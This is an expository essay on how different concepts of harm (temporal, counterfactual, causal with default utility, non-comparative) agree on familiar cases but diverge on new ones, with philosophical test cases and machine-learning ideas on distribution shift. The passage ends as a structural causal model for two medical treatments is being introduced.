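# Different concepts of harm that agree on familiar cases and diverge on new ones

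## What it means for two concepts to pick out the same cases

A concept of harm is whatever a person or a machine uses to sort acts and events into harmful and harmless ones. Two people, or a person and an AI system, can sort every case they have both met in the same way and still use different concepts. The difference stays hidden as long as certain features of the cases occur together, and it appears when a new case has some of those features without the others. Philosophers of language have long studied such differences, mostly with examples about planets and animals. The difference matters because developers want AI systems to avoid harming people, and how well an instruction to avoid harm works depends on the concept of harm the system applies.

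*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) illustrates that dependence with Isaac Asimov's First Law, which says that no robot may injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Nobody can build that law into a system that has no concept of injury or harm. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. If a system had no concept of harm, people would probably notice quickly, but it is much harder to detect a concept that differs from the human one in only a few cases.

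Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, review evidence that people also differ from one another in how they understand a concept and in what they think it includes, though they mostly assume that others share their understanding. They list harm among the concepts whose human and machine versions need comparing. In their own study, 125 participants wrote short personal definitions of various concepts. A classifier used these definitions to predict what each participant would count as an instance of a concept. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of about 89% set by the participants' own consistency. By that measure, a person's definition gives only a fairly rough indication of how they apply the concept.

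### Extension, intension and structure

The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases it applies to. The standard example comes from the philosopher Quine, whose *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) calls the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". If every animal with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, both terms apply to the same animals. This agreement rests on what Quine called accidental matters of fact, so it had to be discovered through anatomy rather than by thinking about what the words mean. Bealer, in *Intensional entities*, limits the example to well-formed creatures, which is sensible because a patient who has lost both kidneys and lives on dialysis still has a heart.

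The *intension* of a concept is the rule that determines what it applies to in every possible situation, including those that never occur. The logician Rudolf Carnap made this idea precise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* explains. On his account, an intension assigns the concept an extension in every complete description of a way the world might be, so two concepts share an intension only if their extensions coincide in all of these descriptions. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings in the actual world, but they would differ in a world with another featherless, two-legged animal. Quine's pair, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", would differ in a world with an animal that pumps blood through a heart but clears its waste through its skin. A concept's intension and the facts together determine its extension, but many different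 intensions are compatible with the same extension.

*Conceptual structure* is what a system uses to decide whether a concept applies, including which features it considers, how it combines them, and what it compares them with. Psychologists often call these features the concept's intension. Durstewitz and Buehler, for example, describe intension as the set of properties that determines membership. Distinguishing structure from intension is useful because two systems can rely on different features and still reach the same verdict in every possible situation.

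### How far agreement can reach

Two concepts have the same extension if they agree on all actual cases, including future ones, and the same intension if they agree on all possible cases. Agreement on the cases someone has seen so far is much weaker than either, and it is all that anyone can observe directly.

This makes the heart and the kidney an imperfect model for harm. If two concepts of harm had exactly the same extension, they would agree about every actual event, past or future, and their differences would show up only in thought experiments. A system that chooses between options is a partial exception, because it also applies its concept to the options it rejects, which never become actual. If two concepts agree on familiar cases but diverge on a new one that actually happens, they never had the same extension and agreed only over a limited range of cases.

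Quine also described this looser relation in discussing explication, the practice of replacing a rough everyday term with a sharper definition. A good replacement has to preserve the uses that were already clear. Quine observed that two definitions can both meet this requirement, since they "may serve interchangeably within the favored contexts but diverge elsewhere". Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke later developed puzzles about how little a finite set of examples determines.

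Machine learning offers a way to put numbers on the range. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, define the agreement between two classifiers A and B relative to a distribution Q, which fixes how often each kind of case comes up:

agreement(A, B; Q) = the probability that A(x) = B(x) when x is a case drawn from Q.

If Q is the distribution that produced the data, the result measures agreement where the data lie. If Q spreads its weight evenly over every combination of input values, the result measures agreement over the whole input space. These two results can differ widely. In one of the paper's demonstrations, on an artificial dataset with two input variables, a support vector machine and a neural network (two standard kinds of classifier) were each wrong on 6% of the test cases, so they must have agreed on at least 88% of them. Over the whole input space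 they agreed on only 45%.

The researchers also compared heavily pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 public datasets. On several, the two trees agreed on more than 80% of the test cases but on less than 30% of the input space. Santos and colleagues call such agreement "fragile under distribution shift". High agreement across the input space can also hide differences on the test cases. Two other classifiers agreed on 95% of the space but differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy, because many test cases fell in the thin bands where they disagreed.

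We cannot use these percentages to predict how often two systems will disagree in use. If points are spread evenly across a space of inputs, many may correspond to nothing that could happen, and there is no obvious space of this kind for acts described in ordinary language. It is safer to conclude only that two systems that agree on the test data may still disagree on other inputs.

Two concepts can agree on every possible case and still differ in structure. For example, one system could identify "equilateral triangles" by measuring sides and another could identify "equiangular triangles" by measuring angles, and both would pick out the same triangles. Philosophers call distinctions between necessarily equivalent contents *hyperintensional*. Concepts of harm can differ in this way too. Suppose that a person's welfare is a simple sum of good and bad things. One system might compare her total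 welfare with and without an act, while another might list each gain and loss the act brings and check whether the losses are larger. The two systems would always agree on whether the act harms her.

Verdicts alone cannot separate these two systems, because they agree on every case, real or imagined. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, defines two models as observationally equivalent under a channel (a given way of getting observations out of them) if the channel yields the same distribution of observations for every query. A richer channel may separate models that a poorer one cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) notes that a 40% chance of getting a job and a 60% chance of failing to get it are the same prospect, yet people who hear the first wording are more inclined to expect success. Sensitivity to wording,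 response times and typical mistakes can all be clues to structure, but they are observations beyond the verdict on the case.

Some philosophers doubt that hyperintensional differences are differences in content at all. Robert Stalnaker holds that someone who fails to see that two sentences are necessarily equivalent has failed to see what one of them expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems implausible for a mathematician who understands every word of a conjecture and wonders whether it is true. The dispute matters little for concepts of harm, because either side can accept that two mechanisms may reach the same answers in different ways.

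### Two rules for harm and four kinds of case

A small example shows how agreement over a limited range comes about. Take two rules for deciding whether an act harms a person.

- Rule A: the act is harmful if she ends up worse off than she was before it.
- Rule B: the act is harmful if she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Rule A and Rule B are both definitions of harm from the philosophical literature, which also contains several competing definitions. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman calls Rule A the simple temporal account and Rule B the worse than the alternative account, and applies both to a case in which a cat scratches its owner. The scratch is a harm under Rule A because the owner was better off before it. It is also a harm under Rule B because he would have been better off if the cat had watched the birds through the window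 instead.

Crossing the two comparisons gives four kinds of case.

| | Worse off than she would otherwise have been (Rule B: harm) | No worse off than she would otherwise have been (Rule B: no harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off than before (Rule A: harm) | A cat scratches her. Present in training. | A doctor slows a decline that nobody can stop. Absent from training. |
| No worse off than before (Rule A: no harm) | Someone blocks her recovery from an illness. Absent from training. | A friend brings her lunch. Present in training. |

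Suppose a system learns about harm only from scratches, lunches and similar cases. Rule A and Rule B fit all of its examples equally well, so they are coextensive on the training cases. They give different results in the other two cells.

The doctor example comes from a case that Immerman calls Slow Decline, in which a patient has a disease that makes him feel steadily worse and a treatment slows the process without stopping it. If his welfare is 50 before the treatment and 35 afterwards, and would have dropped to 20 without it, the doctor has harmed him under Rule A, since 35 is less than 50. Under Rule B she has not, since 35 is more than 20. The blocked recovery example follows a case in Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022), in which a doctor gives a drug that delays the recovery of a patient who was about to get well. If the patient's welfare was 30, stays at 30, and would have risen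 to 70, there is no harm under Rule A and a large harm under Rule B.

Let *b* be her welfare before the act, *a* her welfare after it, and *o* what it would otherwise have been. Rule A tests whether *a* < *b*, and Rule B tests whether *a* < *o*. When her welfare would have stayed the same without the act, *o* equals *b* and the tests are identical. Everyday cases such as a scratch are usually like this, because hardly anyone's welfare would otherwise change in those few seconds. The rules conflict only if *o* ≤ *a* < *b*, as with the doctor, or *b* ≤ *a* < *o*, as with the blocked recovery. In both cases, her welfare would have changed anyway, and the act leaves it between its old level and the level it would have reached without the act.

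Defenders of the temporal comparison have a reply to both cases. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, states the temporal account as a claim about suffering harm, on which a person suffers a harm if and only if she is worse off at one time than she was at an earlier time. In her 2022 paper, Unruh accepts that the declining patient suffers a harm but denies that the doctor is therefore harming him. She argues that the patient whose recovery is late also suffers a harm, because he is worse off than he was before he fell ill. This reply may save the temporal comparison as an account of what it is to suffer harm. But Rule A is about acts, and it takes "before" to mean just before the act, so the reply does not change the table.

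### Training distribution and distribution shift

The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of the cases a system learned from. In the table, these cases are all scratches and lunches. A case is *out of distribution* if its kind is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it, as the slowed decline and the blocked recovery are here. *Distribution shift* is a change, between training and use, in what cases occur or how their features go together.

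The frequency of conflicting cases matters as well as gaps. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training cases come from the two conflicting cells. Someone who labels every case by Rule B would find a system that follows Rule A correct 99.9% of the time. In a hospital ward where 4 cases in 10 are of the conflicting kinds, the figure would drop to 60%, even though neither rule had changed. Santos and colleagues similarly observe that a change in the mix of inputs can change the measured agreement between two classifiers by any amount while their decision boundaries stay the same.

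One kind of shift, *covariate shift*, is a change in the inputs themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) contrasts this with *correlation shift*, in which an association between the data and the labels holds in training but fails in testing. The move to the ward involves both, but the correlation shift causes the problem, because being worse off than before was a reliable sign at home, but not on the ward, of being worse off than one would otherwise have been.

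The term *concept shift* can be confusing because papers use it differently. In the paper on safety assurance, it means that the correct labelling changes while the inputs stay the same, for instance because new knowledge changes the boundary of a category. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for the appearance of new classes at test time. Neither meaning describes the conflict between Rule A and Rule B, which are two fixed concepts applied to new cases.

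A case can be in distribution for one stage of a large AI model's training and out of distribution for another, because developers use different data at different stages. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines the notion separately for each stage. For example, the huge body of text used in pretraining, the early stage of a language model's training, very likely describes doctors who slow a decline. The later examples that taught the model which answers to treat as harmful may include no such doctor. Outsiders often cannot check what pretraining covered, because developers of proprietary models frequently hide some or all of the data.

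### Concept, fact and misreading

Two judges can also give different verdicts on the doctor while sharing a concept of harm. Suppose that both use Rule B, but one wrongly believes that the treatment speeds up the disease, so she calls it harmful. Or suppose that she skims the description, misses the line about the disease, and takes the patient for a healthy man who got worse after an injection. The judges have different concepts of harm if they still disagree once both have read the description properly and accept the same three welfare levels, so the natural check is to settle those points and ask again.

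Factual errors can hide a difference between concepts as easily as they can create the appearance of one. A judge who follows Rule A and wrongly believes that the treatment restored the patient to health will say that the doctor did no harm, and so will a judge who follows Rule B and has the facts right. Shared wording is no better evidence of a shared concept. *Alignment Games* (2026), on collaboration between people and AI systems, locates conceptual misalignment in the different ways collaborators interpret a joint task, whether or not they agree in words. A nurse and a machine could both endorse the sentence "do not harm the patient" and still disagree about whether the doctor did harm.

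Quine thought that nobody had shown how to divide the truth of every statement into a part that language supplies and a part that the world supplies, even though truth depends on both. He noted that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also false if "killed" meant "begat". Rule B raises the same kind of problem. If the doctor had stayed at home, a colleague might have given the same treatment. Suppose one judge compares the patient's condition with no treatment and another compares it with the colleague's treatment. It is not obvious whether they disagree about what would have happened or about which alternative the concept of harm calls for. A description that states all three welfare levels, and says which alternative the third refers to, leaves much less room for this doubt.

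## Four definitions of harm and the cases that divide them

Rule A and Rule B are simple versions of two well-known definitions of harm, the temporal account and the counterfactual comparative account. Two other definitions are prominent in the recent debate. One combines a formal definition of causation with a default level of well-being, and the other uses no comparison. All four classify a mugging as harm, but they differ on deaths that would have happened anyway, gifts that someone decides not to give, and children who could not have existed in good health.

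### The four definitions

Like Rule A, the *temporal account* compares how a person is with how she was before. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, calls it the historical view and counts her as harmed if she is worse off "in some respect". He includes this qualification because a drug might cure a patient's paralysed left hand but paralyse her right little finger, which would harm her even though she is better off overall. He adds the same qualification to the counterfactual account.

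The *counterfactual comparative account* makes the comparison in Rule B. *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna 2015) states it for *overall* harm, which is the balance of an event's good and bad effects. An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur, meaning the one most similar to the actual world, than she is as a result of the event. An event can be *pro tanto* harmful, meaning harmful in one way, without being harmful overall, as when invasive surgery saves a life.

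The *causal account with a default utility* comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). It describes a situation as a set of variables linked by equations. One variable is the outcome for the person, and each possible outcome *o* has a utility *u(o)* between 0 and 1. An outcome can count as harm only if its utility is below a number *d*, the *default utility*. An act *x* that led to outcome *o* harms the person if two conditions hold.

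- H1: *u(o)* < *d*.
- H2: for some alternative act *x′* and some outcome *o′*, doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*, and *u(o)* < *u(o′)*.

The act *strictly* harms her if it also meets a third condition for the same alternative.

- H3: *u(o)* ≤ *u(o″)*, where *o″* is the outcome that would have followed from *x′*.

The outcomes *o′* and *o″* can differ because of what "caused" means in H2. On the *but-for* test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's broader definition, which lets the analyst imagine that the act did not occur while holding some other facts at their actual values. The outcome *o′* may depend on holding those facts fixed, while *o″* is what follows when everything else is free to change.

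On the *non-comparative account*, harm depends only on the state a person is in. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) quotes Elizabeth Harman's version, on which causing someone "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death" is sufficient for harming them. Rabenberg considers a full definition, on which a person suffers harm if and only if she is in a bad state, meaning that some component of her well-being, such as health or friendship, is below the threshold for that component. For Seana Shiffrin, a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it produces a serious clash or gulf between the condition and her will. Richens and colleagues point out that the default utility *d* works much like a threshold for bad states, except that it changes from case to case.

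Suppose a stranger punches a woman and breaks her nose. Her welfare drops from 80 to 60 when it would otherwise have stayed at 80, so she is worse off than she was and than she would have been. If the default is an uninjured life, her outcome falls below it and the punch caused the difference, so H1 and H2 hold. H3 holds too, because nothing else was about to injure her. She is also in pain against her will. Stealing her rent money is likewise a harm under all four definitions, as long as the loss leaves her in real difficulty.

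Only the non-comparative account needs that last proviso, and the accounts can disagree when it isn't met. Shiffrin thinks a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars isn't harmed. Rabenberg thinks she is, though not severely, and that if a thief had taken the money, she would also have been wronged but whether she was harmed would not change.

### Six cases and their verdicts

The table applies the definitions to six cases, one of them in two countries. The counterfactual column uses the closest alternative, as Hanna does, on the assumption that the clubs and the tip would otherwise have been handed over.

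| Case | Temporal | Counterfactual | Causal with default utility | Non-comparative | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart attack kills a man just before a cannonball would have | Harm | No overall harm | Harm | Harm | Kind of causation |
| A man keeps golf clubs he might have given to a friend | No harm | Harm | No harm, unless the clubs were the default | No harm | Baseline |
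| A diner in the United States keeps the tip | No harm | Harm | Harm | No harm, unless the waiter is left in want | Baseline |
| A diner in Europe keeps the tip | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm, unless the waiter is left in want | Baseline |
| A car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | Harm | No harm | Harm, but not strict harm | Harm | Kind of causation, and which alternatives exist |
| A standard drug sets off a rare allergic reaction | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Baseline, if it is a default action |
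| Parents conceive a child who could only have existed with a serious condition | No harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | Badness of the state |

The heart attack example comes from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he is no worse off than he would have been without the heart attack. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

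Beckers and colleagues model the case with one variable for death by heart attack and another for death by cannonball. Batman dies if either occurs, and the cannonball can kill him only if the heart attack has not. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The temporal account gives the same verdict more simply, but it requires assigning a level of well-being to a dead man. Matthew Hanser denies that the dead have one. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, would set it at zero, partly because people speak of being "better off dead".

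Preemption also occurs in more realistic cases. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a rebel group is about to kill the inhabitants of a refugee camp when a military drone bombs the camp. The refugees would have died either way, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

In the golf-club case, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of clubs and decides to keep them. H2 holds because his decision caused Robin to have no clubs. Beckers and colleagues set *d* at the utility of having no clubs, so H1 fails and Batman does not count as harming Robin. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, they would set *d* higher and conclude that Batman harmed him.

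The tip case has the same causal structure as the golf clubs case, and the utilities can be the same too. Beckers and colleagues treat receiving a tip as the default in America, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, and no tip as the default in European countries where waiters do not expect one. They offer no general method for choosing *d* and regard this flexibility as an advantage. But two people could therefore accept H1 to H3 and still disagree about whether the waiter was harmed.

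The car case separates harm from strict harm. An autonomous car detects that it will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Bob, the car's driver, would need up to ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to the injury at the fence and 0 to the collision. On the counterfactual account the car did no harm, since 0.5 is better than 0. To test H2, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary vehicle. Bob would then be unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1. But H3 fails, because without the swerve the car would actually have hit the vehicle. The manufacturer could therefore admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

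Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered around the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The disagreement is over which alternatives were available; the definition of harm stays the same.

The counterfactual account also depends on which alternative the act is compared with. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, though he could have left Batman alone. Compared with the closest alternative, Batman is better off. Beckers and colleagues' formal version of the account requires only that some available alternative would have been better, so it implies that the Joker harmed him. This broader version gets the case right but makes the golf-club problem worse, because almost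 any act leaves someone without a benefit that another act would have brought.

In the allergic reaction case, a doctor prescribes a suitable drug, and a very rare reaction leaves the patient far worse off than her illness did. All four definitions count this as harm, but the case is a problem for a different version of the counterfactual account, in which the analyst compares the act with a *default action*.

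The last case is an instance of Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*, which *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) lists among five serious objections to that account. Suppose that a couple conceive a child who will have a serious and painful condition but a life worth living. If they had waited, they would have had a different child. The child they did have was never in a better state, and she would not have existed if they had waited, so neither comparison shows a harm. H2 also fails, assuming that not existing would have been no better for her. It could be satisfied only if she could have existed without the condition, which the case rules out. Harman's account, which needs no comparison, counts the case as a harm because the parents' decision brought about the child's painful condition.

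One of Rabenberg's examples shows a drawback of this verdict. Someone has lost an arm, and an imperfect sorcerer gives him a new one that hurts whenever he raises it above his head. In many cases where a helper leaves someone better off but still badly off, Harman can reply that the helper did not cause the bad state, but only prevented a worse one. Here, however, the sorcerer caused a new state, that of having a mediocre arm. Rabenberg thinks that Harman has to say the sorcerer harmed the patient, and that this is implausible. It is hard to see how she could avoid saying so without bringing some comparison back into her definition, and a comparison might also imply that the parents did no harm.

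### Defences of the counterfactual account

Bradley considers the golf clubs and heart attack cases very serious problems for the counterfactual account. Its defenders have put a good deal of work into addressing them.

Klocksiem's answer to the golf clubs depends on which possible world is closest. In his example, as Hanna reports it, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Archie's plan to give the hat away may have been so tentative that he would have kept it anyway. If so, his decision left Jughead no worse off, and the account does not imply harm. Hanna replies that this depends on Archie's reasons. If Archie had a firm plan and a pretentious fashion critic talked him out of it, Jughead might well have received the hat had Archie not changed his mind, and the account implies harm.

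Hanna's own defence is to accept that Batman harms Robin, if only a little. In Bradley's original version, the Joker persuades Batman to keep the clubs. Hanna argues that the Joker, by changing Batman's mind, deprives Robin of a benefit and so harms him. Since Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, it must harm him too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they tend to moralize harm, calling an act harmful more readily when they think it is wrong or badly meant.

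He also denies that every missed benefit is a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which the idea never occurred to him, so Robin wouldn't get the car there either. For readers who still think the golf clubs are too trivial to count as a harm, Hanna suggests requiring a minimum loss. His defence of the definition is reasonable, but it makes harm less serious. A rule against harming people would then cover changes of mind about presents, and Hanna accepts that some harms may matter less than popular moral principles suggest. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) instead separates principles about whether harm exists from principles about who is responsible for it.

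Klocksiem and Hanna both describe the heart attack as pro tanto harmful (harmful in one way) but not harmful overall. To explain why causing a death that was coming anyway is harmful at all, Hanna draws on Neil Feit's idea of *plural harm*, in which several events together harm a person. If two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him, removing one would not have saved him, but removing both would. Likewise, the heart attack and the cannonball together deprive Batman of his future. Bradley grants that this reply is somewhat plausible. If Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably would not care which of the two killed him, though Hanna adds that he would care which hurt more.

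Alastair Norcross has a harder case. An enraged basketball coach chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered him if he hadn't learned some self-control in anger management. The counterfactual account implies that the choking benefited the philosopher overall, and according to Hanna, so does Feit's account. Hanna thinks this is correct if the coach had almost no control over himself, but not if he acted freely. For free acts, he therefore compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of the same type. The agent's most fundamental intention, in this case to hurt the philosopher, determines the type. Without that intention, the coach would presumably have left him alone.

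Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* gives a counterexample to Hanna's revision. Suppose the coach also believes that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If he had not set out to hurt the philosopher, he would have hit him with the bat to improve him, which would have been worse than the choking. Hanna's revision then implies that the choking did no harm.

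Immerman proposes comparing the act with doing nothing. This gives the right result in both versions, and also when someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words but would otherwise have offered her a meal, which would have made her happier still. The kind words count as a harm if they are compared with the meal, but not if they are compared with doing nothing. Taken literally, though, Immerman's test means that doing nothing can never count as a harm, so the American diner who leaves without tipping would not count as harming anyone.

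Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that the counterfactual account is wrong to evaluate every act by the same criterion. In his view, a situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and the account should give priority to the alternatives that bear on those questions. de Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, also criticises such accounts, but holds that objections from special cases have limited force.

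Because of these revisions, two people who both accept a counterfactual definition may still have a hidden difference like the one between Rule A and Rule B. Hanna, Immerman and Thieme all compare what happened with an alternative, but they choose the alternative differently. For an unprovoked punch, they would normally choose the same one, in which the attacker leaves the victim alone, but Hanna and Immerman choose different alternatives in the case of the coach with the baseball bat.

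### Default action or default utility

Richens and colleagues also start from the counterfactual account, but they let the analyst choose the action for comparison. Their full definition covers uncertain outcomes and supports the theorems in the next section. When nothing is uncertain, it reduces to

harm of *a* = max{0, *U(ā)* − *U(a)*},

where *U(a)* is the utility the person actually gets and *U(ā)* is the utility she would have got if the agent had taken the default action *ā*. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, the default is that she keeps them. Keeping them then does no harm, because the two terms are equal. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him.

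Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can never do harm on this definition. In the allergic-reaction case, the most obvious default is the standard prescription, which is what the doctor wrote, so the harm is zero even though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and does not mark an action as morally preferable. It is trivially true that no action is harmful compared with itself. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants to know how she would have fared without treatment, so the right default is no treatment. If a doctor fails to give a standard treatment and the patient dies, the comparison should be with giving that treatment. This answers the objection, but the analyst must still work out which comparison a question calls for.

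Preemption calls for a further choice about which effects to count. Richens and colleagues introduce *path-specific harm*, which counts only the effects an action has through selected causal routes. In one of their two cases, Alice steals one dollar from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob, who dies painlessly, before his captor can torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues think that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery and not, in the relevant sense, in the shooting. They therefore ignore her effect on the other thief but include her effect on the captor.

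Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets an analyst tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way of choosing paths. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who estimate treatment effects also have to choose a baseline and which causal paths to include. Both points seem right. The choice may be legitimate, but nothing in the causal model alone justifies treating the robbery and the shooting differently. If the default is being unharmed, both count as harm but not strict harm under H1 to H3.

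Richens and colleagues give their own counterexamples to the default utility. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. The first sharpshooter did not actually fire. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine a rescue attempt, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. Intuitively, the officer did not harm the soldier, but under H1 and H2 he did. H3 does not change this verdict, because the soldier's actual death is no better than his death after a rescue attempt, so the harm even counts as strict.

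A second counterexample extends the golf-club case. Alice keeps her clubs, as she is entitled to, without knowing that Eve plans to rob Bob and would not dare to if he were holding one. Eve then robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, *d* has to be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice's decision also satisfies H1, and it satisfies H2 because Bob would have been better off with a club. The solution for Batman and Robin doesn't work here because the default utility applies to Bob's outcome, and Alice and Eve both contributed to that outcome. Default actions can distinguish them because each agent has their own. Alice's can be to keep her clubs, and Eve's can be to leave Bob alone.

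In the third example, someone later compensates the victim for a loss. Bob has one dollar. Alice steals *K* dollars through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him *K* dollars. He ends up with one dollar, so if *d* is the utility of having one dollar, H1 fails and the theft did no harm. Richens and colleagues get a harm of *K* by using a default in which Alice steals nothing and by excluding the path from the theft to Eve's gift. If they included that path, the harm would be zero on their definition too, since Eve would have given nothing without the theft. The example therefore supports path-specific harm more than it supports default actions.

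Richens and colleagues also criticize the quantitative version of the default-utility account, which compares an outcome with the best that any available action would have achieved. Suppose a drug never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment, but some patients who die on it would have survived on another drug. Under the quantitative account, the first drug causes harm, whereas doctors would normally call it less effective. Another objection is that checking the definition means searching through possible actions and sets of facts to hold fixed, which quickly becomes impractical. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is computationally intractable but expect many practical questions to need only a few variables.

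Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in the journal version of their paper, respond to the drowning soldier with a simpler case. An officer can order two soldiers to shoot a man, but one of them is an enemy spy who will do the opposite of what he hears, so the man dies whatever the officer does. People readily agree that the officer caused the death if he gave the order, but much less readily if he did not, although the causal structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem about causation in general and set it aside. They note that a common approach is to add norms to the analysis of causation, which would bring in a judgement about how the officer ought to behave, much as a default action often does.

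Of these examples, Alice and Eve seem to count most against a single default utility, and the robbery and the shooting against any claim that a default action alone settles whether someone was harmed. Both definitions require information that the causal facts do not supply. Beckers and colleagues' definition requires a level of well-being that counts as the default for the victim, and Richens and colleagues' requires a choice of which alternative and which causal paths matter for each agent.

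### One concept, several concepts or a jumble

Bradley responds to these difficulties more radically, by recommending that we replace the notion of harm with better-behaved notions. In the same passage, which Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble." Immerman quotes his advice to avoid appealing to harm in moral theorizing at all.

According to Rabenberg, Bradley wants a definition of harm to fit clear cases, apply to different kinds of beings, and explain what all harms have in common. It should not assume that harming is wrong or rely on a particular theory of well-being, and it should make harm something worth caring about and a sensible subject for moral restrictions. Rabenberg treats these requirements as guidelines and doubts the strongest readings of the last two, because a trivial harm is still a harm. On that view, even if no definition met all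 of them, that would not show that the concept is worthless. One reason to keep it, according to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, is that several moral principles depend on it, including the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

Northcott thinks there is one concept of harm and that it always involves a contrast. The same event can harm a person compared with one alternative but not another, and context usually shows which is meant. Once someone specifies the contrast, the answer is at least as objective as the counterfactuals behind it. Norcross also holds that acts harm only relative to an alternative, and concludes that harm cannot play a fundamental role in ethics. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the standard account against him. Richens and colleagues instead distinguish different types of harm. In their view, whether Alice harmed Bob by shooting him has no single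 answer, because her act did direct harm but no harm in total.

Evidence about ordinary speakers could help decide between these views, but there is little of it. Philosophers mostly rely on their own intuitions, and Rabenberg warns that other people will have different ones. Specialists' intuitions certainly differ. Bradley and Hanna disagree about the golf clubs, and Beckers and colleagues find harm in the car case, while Carlson, Johansson and Risberg find none in a nearly identical case.

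The closest experimental work is about causation. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, investigates whether enabling harm is a third category alongside doing and allowing it, as psychological research on causal judgement suggests. Richens and colleagues cite psychological findings that people are more likely to attribute harm to an agent who causes it directly than to one who causes it as a side effect. These findings suggest that how an agent causes harm affects ordinary judgements of harm, but they do not show which baseline people use or whether everyone uses the same one.

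If people share one concept of harm with a variable baseline, an American and a European who disagree about the waiter should agree once both know which baseline to use. Stating a baseline will not change the verdict of anyone who uses a non-comparative concept. No published survey seems to have asked ordinary speakers about these six cases with the baseline stated.

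## Outcome-based and counterfactual harm in a changed environment

When every definition of harm leads a system to the same action, it matters little in practice which one the system uses. Richens and colleagues proved that their counterfactual definition and goals that depend only on outcomes can lead to the same action in one environment and to different actions once the environment changes. Their argument starts with two medical treatments.

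### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 has the same recovery rate. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors still systematically favour treatment 1, because some patients who die on treatment 2 would have lived without it, which is never true of treatment 1.

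To work out how many, they use a *structural causal model*. Such a model consists of variables, some of them unobserved background factors, and rules that determine each outcome from the other variables. In this example there are three independent background factors. Half of all patients are robust enough to survive the disease, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The rules are:

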